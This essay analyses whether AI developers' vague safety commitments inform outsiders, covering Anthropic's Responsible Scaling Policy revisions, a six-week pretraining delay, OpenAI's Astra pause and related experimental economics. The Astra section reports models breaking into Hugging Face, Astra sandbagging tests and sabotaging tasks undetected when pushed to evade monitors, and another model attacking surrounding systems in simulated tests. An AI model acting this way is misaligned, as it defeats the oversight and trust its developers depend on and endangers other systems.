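After Anthropic loosened its response to automated AI research, it made the threshold more precise. Readers pointed out that the wording in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) could refer either to progress in AI as a whole or to the productivity of researchers. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) specified that it meant progress in AI as a whole. A further revision followed in July.

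| Version | What counts as automated AI research |
|---|---|
| 3.0, February 2026 | A model could make as much progress in one year as AI typically made in two between 2018 and 2024 |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or progress is twice as fast as it would be without much help from AI |
| 3.4, July 2026 | As in 3.1, but progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest pace Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI |

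The July version (3.4) is also harder to reach than the April version (3.1). Suppose AI would improve fourfold this year without help from AI, but in the past it improved ninefold a year over several generations. Doubling the pace would then mean a 16-fold improvement under the April version and an 81-fold improvement under the July version. If automation produced a 30-fold improvement, the model would be past the April threshold but well short of the July one. Anthropic also replaced the requirement that the trend "could lead" to even faster progress with a requirement that it "seems likely to lead" to it.

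Learning can explain all of this. Readers found an ambiguity and Anthropic removed it. In July Anthropic also excluded the case where AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes, because the threshold is meant to mark the start of runaway self-improvement.

Fear of breach can also explain it. As long as crossing the threshold could have obliged Anthropic to pause, an exact definition would have been dangerous to the company. After February, crossing it led mainly to security projects, monitoring and reports, so the company could be exact with less risk. The developer in the earlier example does the same when it makes one half of the promise clear after making the other half vague.

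A model past the threshold can still trigger an outside review and, if Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors, a delay. An exact threshold makes it somewhat harder for Anthropic to avoid these duties, although a higher threshold makes them less likely to arise.

A threshold can become sharper without becoming harder to reach in every respect. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The old wording covered models that could "significantly help" a capable team make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. The new wording covers models that could replace a rare kind of specialist, of whom there might be only hundreds in the world, compared with what a team could do using the best models of 2023. Replacing such a specialist is a more demanding test than helping significantly, but the damage requirement is now easier to meet because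 the weapons have to be only about as damaging as COVID-19. A company that just wanted to stay below its thresholds would have had no reason to change the damage requirement.

Loosening the response may also have relieved the pressure on Anthropic to judge that its models were below their thresholds, as Karnofsky hoped. In Crawford and Sobel's game, this corresponds to a smaller bias. If the bias fell from 0.2 to 0.05, for example, the developer's reports could remove 81 percent of the variance instead of 27 percent. Outsiders might then learn more about how capable a model was, even though they knew less about how the company would respond.

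An exact definition also doesn't guarantee an exact measurement. In METR's report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in November that the abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. To apply its threshold, Anthropic has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI, which nobody can observe. The definition has improved since February, but the company could still be unsure whether a model meets it.

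### Fourteen days and six weeks

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic made two promises that need almost no interpretation. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced them in an essay calling for new legislation on the pace of AI development. Under a "speed limit" on self-improvement, the company will wait 14 days before it lets a new frontier model help build its successors (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks*). It will also delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Faisal, 2026; Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

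The forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation that Anthropic had decided the next generation required better alignment and security than it had at the time. No incident prompted the delay. Amodei called it "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose nearly half of it in six weeks.

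All three explanations predict exact wording here. The delay is measured in days, so ignorance doesn't prevent the company from being precise. The company knew roughly what it would lose by the delay and had already begun it, so it ran little risk of an embarrassing breach. And a company that wants credit for its restraint has a strong reason to describe a real sacrifice exactly.

The condition for ending the delay is much less exact. According to Faisal, Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, but Anthropic decides what counts as satisfactory. In the same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that if Anthropic ever stopped believing that it could build AI safely, "we would stop," but he gives no test for that belief. The wording becomes looser as the possible sacrifice grows from two weeks to six and then to the whole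 business. Fear of breaking a commitment would explain this, but so would ignorance, because the largest sacrifice is also the hardest to plan for.

The six-week delay gives some substance to Anthropic's statement that it "would strongly consider pausing" where its specific commitments don't apply. Amodei presents the delay as the company's own initiative. Nine months earlier, Karnofsky had written that he did not believe any leading company would slow down significantly and unilaterally because of a policy like this. Six weeks may or may not be significant, but the delay shows that the loose wording did not mean Anthropic would never delay anything.

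Outsiders can't easily confirm that the delay is real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges Anthropic's record mixed, since the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not, and considers even its best practices "woefully inadequate." Independent evaluators who now work inside Anthropic with employee-like access could help settle the question, if the company lets them see its training schedule and publish what they find.

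### An exact measure without a limit

On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before its models passed each limit. OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so a lower number is better. Researchers often use its logarithm, called the loss.

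Perplexity is far more exact than a phrase such as "meaningful counterfactual assistance," but OpenAI did not set the threshold. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the proposal would base the first limit on whether people could still monitor what models do. The proposal did not specify where that limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to those that did not.

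Ignorance is a good explanation for the missing number. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss figures in reply and described three drawbacks of using loss to set a limit. Loss doesn't reflect the later training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so it misses much of what makes them capable. Developers could also game it easily, and a limit on loss would push them to do more of the later training instead. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in how dangerous they are, and nobody can yet say which value should be the limit.

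OpenAI also had an ordinary diplomatic reason to leave the number open. It was inviting its rivals to agree on shared limits, and a figure it chose alone might have looked like an attempt to hold them back.

Neither reason explains why OpenAI didn't propose an inspector or a penalty. A company can suggest who should enforce a speed limit before anyone has decided what the limit should be. Enforcement would turn the proposal from cheap talk into a binding commitment, so its absence fits both conflict of interest and fear of breach. However, OpenAI did accept some disadvantage by publishing its figures. In a passage in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that publishing them gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand."

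### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The most useful evidence would be a developer's private criteria. If a company's leaders had privately agreed on the exact test result that would make them pause, but published only the phrase "significantly help," ignorance could not explain the vague wording. If their private discussions were as vague as the published text, ignorance would be a much more plausible explanation.

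Two pieces of evidence suggest, though not conclusively, that developers' private knowledge is more precise than what they publish. OpenAI had internal perplexity figures going back to GPT-3.5, while its public ratings distinguished far fewer levels. But a company can measure capability finely without having decided at what level to act. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky mentions that he has "a private document" on the circumstances that he thinks would call for a unilateral pause. It contains his own views, not company policy, and he writes that he may publish a version of it. Still, someone who helped write the policy has thought about the question in more detail than the policy provides.

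Finding that a developer has private criteria would not show whether its vagueness comes from a conflict of interest or fear of breach, because both predict that it knows more than it publishes. A regulator might be able to tell them apart by promising to keep the developer's exact criteria secret and never to punish it for departing from them. A developer that feared only a visible breach could accept, while one that wanted to hide from the regulator how little it was willing to sacrifice would still refuse or would exaggerate.

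If a developer sets each rule at its honest best guess, later evidence should lead it to tighten its rules about as often as it loosens them. Anthropic lengthened its testing interval, dropped the buffer and the 1 percent rule, narrowed the list of attackers and stopped committing to the industry-wide standards, all of which loosened its rules. If each change were equally likely to loosen or tighten the rules, all five would go in the same direction only about 6 percent of the time. But three of the five came in a single revision, so they may not be independent, and a different list of changes could give a different result.

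Over the same period, Anthropic tightened many of its own reporting and oversight requirements. Its risk reports now cover some models it uses only internally, it has to disclose when it removes information from the public version, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside review. Anthropic has therefore mostly relaxed the rules that could slow its work and tightened those that mainly require it to explain itself, a pattern that ignorance alone would not produce. Karnofsky would reply that Anthropic derived its original goals from what would make the risk low, not from best guesses about what it could achieve, so experience was always likely to push them in one direction.

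Anthropic's decision in January will be a small test. If the company publishes the standard it was waiting to meet and evidence that it has done so, outsiders can compare that standard with the vague one it announced in November. If it resumes training after exactly six weeks without explaining what changed, they will have more reason to suspect that the schedule determined the standard.

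## Whether listeners learn from coarse statements

Suppose regulators think a developer has a 50 percent chance of keeping a safeguard under pressure, and raise that estimate to 80 percent after reading its safety framework. If about 80 percent of the developers that publish such a framework do keep the safeguard, the regulators have learned something. If only half do, reading the framework has made their estimate less accurate. Showing that coarse statements inform people therefore requires evidence both that listeners change their beliefs and that the speakers' later conduct justifies the change.

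### Senders who reveal too much and receivers who trust too much

Economists have tested Crawford and Sobel's game in the laboratory since the 1990s. In the first test, reported in *An experimental study of strategic information transmission* (Dickhaut, McCabe and Mukherji, 1995), four senders and four receivers played 12 rounds in changing pairs. Each sender saw a number from 1 to 4 and could report a single number or a range, such as "2 to 4," before the receiver chose a number. As the conflict of interest grew, messages became less informative and the receivers' choices matched the truth less often, though matches fell only slightly between neighboring levels of conflict. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), who surveyed such experiments, add that no equilibrium explains the players' behavior when the conflict was more severe.

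Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, ran a larger version, mostly with undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. The truth s was 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, and the receiver chose an action a from 1 to 9. The sender's bias was d:

receiver's points = 110 − 10 × |s − a|^1.4
sender's points = 110 − 10 × |s + d − a|^1.4

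Players were anonymous and met the same partner at most once, so nobody could build a reputation. The sender named one or more numbers, and the computer passed one of them to the receiver at random. In theory, senders should be fully honest at a bias of 0.5, use two categories at 1.2 or 2, and send uninformative messages at 4.

The table compares the predicted and actual correlations. A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no such relationship.

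| Bias d | Truth and message: predicted, actual | Message and action: predicted, actual | Truth and action: predicted, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.97 | 1.00, 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75, 0.90 | 0.87, 0.92 | 0.87, 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50, 0.73 | 0.71, 0.79 | 0.71, 0.62 |
| 4 | 0, 0.39 | 0, 0.54 | 0, 0.21 |

The actual correlations fall as the bias grows, which is the theory's main prediction. But at every bias above 0.5, senders revealed more and receivers relied on their messages more than the theory predicts. Even at a bias of 4, where messages should have been uninformative, they conveyed some information about the truth.

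This extra communication did not help the receivers much. At the two middle biases, their actions followed the truth slightly less closely than predicted. At a bias of 4, they earned 65.8 points on average, but would have earned 71.6 if they had ignored every message and always chosen 5. The senders earned 36.9 points, more than the predicted 29.5.

The messages contained useful information, but the receivers lost points because most of them did not know how far to discount what they heard. When the message was "5," the true number averaged only 3.25. A receiver who chose 5 could expect about 70 points, compared with about 80 for choosing 3.

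Cai and Wang think that players differ in how many steps ahead they reason. Some senders tell the truth and some receivers believe what they are told, while other senders exaggerate by the amount of their bias and other receivers subtract that amount. About three-quarters of the players fitted one of these patterns or a more sophisticated one. Receivers make large mistakes when they subtract a bias of 4 from an honest message or trust an exaggerated one. The players showed no clear sign of learning in a session of 31 rounds.

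These experiments give less support to the other half of the theory. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* reports that, across 25 years of results, greater conflict of interest does reduce communication, but there is little or no evidence of the ranges the theory predicts. Senders mostly add some amount to the true value, much as the language models in an earlier experiment did. If people with a conflict of interest don't naturally use broad categories, then a developer's broad categories may have another cause. However, students in a two-hour laboratory session are a poor model for a company's lawyers.

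Buyers were also too trusting in a market experiment by Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz, which Blume, Lai and Lim describe. Sellers knew whether an asset's quality was low, medium or high, and could say anything about it. Buyers often believed optimistic claims and bid more than the asset was worth, even though the two sides' interests conflicted so strongly that buyers should have ignored anything the sellers said.

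Experience does not reliably correct excessive trust. In one experiment in the survey, some receivers kept following recommendations against their own interests through 40 rounds. In another, two senders with hidden biases exaggerated more and more until communication broke down. Outsiders who trust developers too much now might therefore continue to do so, or might eventually stop believing even accurate statements.

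### Announcing what you will do

Those players were reporting facts, whereas safety frameworks mostly describe what a company intends to do. *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* (Crawford, 1998) covers experiments in which players stated their intentions. In several of them, two players each chose between a safe option and a joint project that paid well only if both joined. Without communication, almost no pairs succeeded. When one player could announce a choice beforehand, 53 percent of pairs succeeded, and when both could, 90 percent did.

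Clark, Kay and Sefton then changed the payoffs so that a player would want the other to join even when not planning to join themselves. Players announced just as often as before that they would join, but their partners believed them far less. A promise to pause resembles this second version, because a developer benefits from outsiders' trust whether or not it intends to pause. People can evidently be skeptical of such promises when they see the speaker's motive. However, the players in the experiment knew each other's payoffs, while readers of a framework have to guess how much a pause would cost the developer.

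### Ranges instead of exact lies

Allowing senders to be imprecise can make them more informative. In an experiment at Clemson University in 2011, 42 students played a game in which the truth was a number from 1 to 5 and the sender wanted the receiver to choose a higher number than the truth. In theory, no message should have conveyed any information. The sender had to name a single number in one version of the game, but could also choose one of three ranges, such as "1, 2, or 3," in another.

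Senders who could choose between an exact message and a range used a range 45 percent of the time. When ranges were allowed, the average gap between the truth and the message fell from 1.52 to 1.22, so messages became more accurate. The average gap between the message and the receiver's choice fell from 1.30 to 0.98, so receivers trusted the messages more. When senders had to be exact, 15 percent of their messages were true, compared with 57 percent of the ranges.

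A sender who saw a 1 could write "1, 2, or 3," which exaggerated the number without being false. As in the Tilburg experiment, imprecise messages replaced some lies. The remaining exact messages became more reliable because fewer were gross exaggerations. Receivers' choices were still too high on average.

Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann found the opposite in a game where senders could be imprecise but could not lie. Senders used imprecision to exploit naive receivers, and policies that imposed precision improved both the flow of information and those receivers' welfare.

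The two results are compatible because senders who could not give a range would have acted differently in each game. In the Clemson game they would often have told an exact lie, while in the game with no lying they would have had to tell the exact truth. If the same holds for AI developers, a rule requiring exact thresholds and test results would help readers most where someone can check the figures, and without checks it might only lead developers to exaggerate more precisely.

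### Do safety frameworks change anyone's mind?

No published survey, forecasting study or study of market prices appears to measure how safety frameworks change outsiders' expectations. The available evidence is anecdotal and mixed. One critic of Anthropic recalled people making plans that assumed the company would keep its models safe from Chinese spies, while another observer complained that hardly anyone took notice of what the frameworks contained.

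Press coverage of OpenAI in August 2026 suggests that some journalists took its framework seriously. Axios described the slowdown as "required by the company's preparedness framework" in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Fortune wrote in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development. But both articles appeared after OpenAI announced what it was doing, so they don't show that anyone had expected a pause.

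Share prices don't help much either. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares when they first issued their frameworks, and a framework has little effect on the value of a company as large as Google or Microsoft.

Researchers could easily test directly whether readers learn from a framework. They could show it to half of a group of forecasters, then ask the whole group how likely the developer is to delay a release by at least a month if a model crosses a threshold. If both halves gave the same answers, readers would have learned nothing about this question from the framework. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its framework would have been a good occasion to compare a firmer promise with a looser one from the same company. With enough real cases, researchers could also check which forecasts were right.

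### Vague climate promises and emissions

Researchers have measured both words and conduct in corporate climate policy. Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024), in *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives*, used a language model to find climate commitments in companies' annual reports. They collected 14,584 reports from about 1,500 large companies for the years 2010 to 2020. The model sorted commitments into specific ones, with numbers or other measurable targets, and nonspecific ones. Each report's score was

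cheap talk index = nonspecific commitments / all commitments

A company that made ten commitments, seven of them without measurable targets, would score 0.7 on the index. The index measures specificity, which is different from cheap talk in the economists' sense, because a company can face no consequences for stating an exact target but legal consequences for a vague statement in an annual report.

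Commitments became nearly 20 percent more common over the decade. Bingler and colleagues write in an article for investors that the ratio of nonspecific commitments to those with measurable targets rose by almost 80 percent.

Bingler and colleagues also compared each company's index with the change in its emissions, allowing for its country and industry trends. In slides on the study, they conclude that "cheap talkers increase emissions more." Their figures support this only for 2017 to 2020, when companies with vaguer commitments had significantly faster growth in total emissions, which include those of suppliers and customers. They found no significant relationship for the whole period from 2010 to 2020.

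The comparison also uses promises and emissions from the same year, so it doesn't test whether vague words predict what a company does later. In another test, companies with vaguer commitments in one year tended to have more environmental controversies in the news the next year. This relationship was clear from 2017 onward but weaker over the whole decade.

This evidence doesn't show that vagueness causes pollution, because a company that expects to grow quickly may avoid promising numbers when it knows its emissions will rise. The cause hardly matters to a listener trying to predict what a company will do, since vague wording would be a useful warning sign either way. But the link appears in one four-year period and not over the decade, so vague wording may not be a dependable sign.

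Outside pressure seems to be associated with more specific promises. Companies that the investor group Climate Action 100+ had singled out for engagement had an index about 4 to 6 percentage points lower than others. Companies that publicly supported a set of voluntary disclosure recommendations had a somewhat higher index in most of the comparisons. If AI developers behave similarly, outsiders would learn less from developers signing a general pledge like the one in Seoul than from investors repeatedly asking them for figures.

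*Do firms walk the climate talk?* (Dzielinski, Eugster and colleagues, 2024) reaches a more favorable conclusion from what managers say in conference calls with investors. Climate talk generally predicted lower emissions. After the Paris Agreement of 2015, however, only managers' answers to questions still did, perhaps because every company had learned to include climate talk in its prepared opening remarks.

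A safety framework is closer to a prepared remark than an answer to a question. This suggests regulators could learn more by questioning a developer about a specific case than by rereading its policy. Dzielinski and colleagues also found that climate talk didn't predict lower emissions in the United States, where most of the leading AI developers are based. Share prices there reacted badly to such talk, so it at least didn't mislead investors.

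### Scoring the White House commitments

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats. A company got a point for each indicator if documents it had published by the end of 2024 contained enough evidence that it had done what it promised.

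The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 percent, while the ten other companies averaged 41.

The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, averaging 17 percent, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. Their best result was 92 percent for marking AI-generated audio and images, but many companies got these points automatically because they made no such models.

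These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish information, and a company might have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies with low scores may have kept their commitments without publishing the evidence. The scores also don't show that the commitments changed what companies did. For example, every company got the point for reporting its models' capabilities, which it would probably have advertised anyway.

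The scoring provides evidence about vague promises. Two researchers separately marked each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, and initially disagreed about 117 of them. Random marking with the same overall pass rate would have produced about 239 disagreements, so the wording did guide them. But even specialists with the documents in front of them disagreed about whether a company had kept its word in almost a quarter of cases.

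Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording. For example, the companies had committed "generally" to protecting children without specifying what this required. Meta received the point for working with child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Even an outsider who knew that a company would keep such a vague promise would not know what it would do.

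### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

The White House study covers a wide range of ordinary practices, but the thresholds in safety frameworks matter most in rare cases, when a model is dangerous enough to call for burdensome measures. Anthropic reached such a point in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 safeguards against theft and against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It had not established that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, but it could no longer rule this out.

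Readers of Anthropic's policy could have predicted this response. The policy at the time required Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless the company could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. This rule made the vague phrase "significantly help" more informative than it would have been alone, because readers knew how Anthropic was supposed to resolve doubtful cases. On the same day, the company released a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, under its ordinary safeguards, so it was not giving every model the same label.

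Readers would have predicted the details less accurately. Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers its security had to stop that same month, so anyone relying on the earlier list would have expected stronger protection against insiders. The company also found these safeguards manageable. Its conduct was good evidence that it would accept moderate burdens because of an uncertain danger, but little evidence of what it would do if the next step required a long pause. It partly answered that question in February 2026, when it dropped its unilateral commitment to its most demanding standards.

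### Astra in August and September 2026

OpenAI's framework promised a more drastic response at its highest threshold, which was to "halt further development" until the company had specified adequate safeguards. The table compares this and related wording with what OpenAI did. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for doing them well.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What a reader of the framework could have expected |
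|---|---|---|
| July | After its models broke into Hugging Face, it paused research runs in which advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Nothing specific, since OpenAI had not rated any model Critical |
| August 7 | It announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and paused work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls | A halt if Astra was Critical, but no definite response to a mere possibility |
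| August 18 | It disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, kept its largest planned run on hold, and promised to revise the framework | A revised framework before any model reached Critical |
| August 28 | It restarted the large run under new safety and security requirements | Development resuming once OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards |
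| September 1 | It confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release | A halt, unless adequate safeguards were already specified |
| September 3 | It released Astra | Release only if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |

The framework gave readers roughly the right idea of what would happen. They would have expected OpenAI to slow down and strengthen its security before releasing a Critical model, and the company did both. It even acted before it was sure of the rating, as Anthropic had.

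OpenAI never announced that it had stopped all work on Astra, so a reader who took "halt" literally would have been wrong. On August 7, it paused only the activities that fell short of its new controls. On August 18, it reported that some training and testing already met the requirements, while "a significant number of workloads" remained paused. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) also reported that OpenAI had paused only portions of the work and still intended to release the model.

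OpenAI could reply that the clause required a halt only until it had specified safeguards, and that it began specifying them on August 7. On that literal reading, work that met the new requirements never had to stop.

The order of events also made the clause hard to test. OpenAI had restarted its largest run four days before it announced that Astra was definitely Critical, and it declared the safeguards adequate in the same announcement. The public therefore never had a period when it knew that a model was Critical and could watch whether development halted. This timing is consistent with a careful company acting early, and also with a company delaying an inconvenient rating until it no longer mattered.

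The wording helped readers least in predicting the release itself. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers pushed Astra to evade the company's monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. Monitoring was one of the main safeguards, so a reader might have expected these findings to delay the release.

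OpenAI had evidence on the other side from a simulated test it had built to see whether a model facing very difficult tasks would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its work. Without safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none. Readers of the framework could not have predicted how OpenAI would weigh this result against the weaker monitoring.

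### What caused the pause?

A pause is evidence for the value of a framework only if the framework helped cause it. After the Hugging Face break-in in July, any developer would have had reason to stop and repair its systems. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, describes further pressure from security incidents involving Anthropic and Meta models and from efforts in Congress to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill.

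OpenAI's explanations differ in emphasis. According to Fortune, the company told reporters on August 18 that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically." In its announcement that day, it mentioned the Hugging Face incident, the possible Critical rating, and rapid progress in its research. On September 1, it wrote that it had paused certain training for two weeks "after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident."

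The timing suggests that the incident caused at least the first pauses. OpenAI stopped some research runs immediately after the break-in, but did not conclude that Astra might be Critical until the night of August 6. It has not published the exact dates of the two-week training pause. If that pause also began in July, the Critical threshold can't have triggered it.

Other measures are more closely connected to the framework. OpenAI already required monitoring for reinforcement learning and tests in which its most capable models used tools. After August 7, it extended this requirement to every use of Astra with tools, citing the possible Critical rating. Monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing power needed for the work it covers. OpenAI also applied its strictest security requirements to work on Astra. The possible rating therefore seems to have affected which safeguards OpenAI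 applied to Astra, even if the company would have paused some training without it.

How much outsiders should learn from the pause depends on how likely a less committed company would have been to pause too. Suppose they think there is a 50 percent chance that OpenAI is committed to keeping its promises, and that a committed company would pause in 90 percent of such situations. If a less committed company would pause in only 10 percent of them, the pause should raise their confidence that OpenAI is committed from 50 to 90 percent. But if a major security breach would make even a less committed company pause 60 percent of the time, their confidence should rise only to 60 percent.

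Claude Opus 4 and Astra are also only two cases, from different companies. A developer that kept half of its difficult promises would keep two in a row a quarter of the time. More cases don't necessarily improve the record. In the disputes over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and xAI's coding model, each company argued that its promise did not cover the model.

The public cases may also be atypical. Outsiders hear about a threshold when a developer announces that a model may have reached it, but not when a developer persuades itself that a model is just below the threshold. A list of announced precautions could therefore look excellent even if developers often avoided the ratings that would have required precautions.

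Both companies also faced fairly modest burdens. Astra reached the public less than four weeks after OpenAI first suspected it was Critical, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its new safeguards in place. In the earlier example of a developer with a bias of 0.1, a listener who sees the developer keep a strong promise under a burden of 0.4 should raise the estimated chance that it would withstand a burden of 0.8 from 29 percent to only 33 percent.
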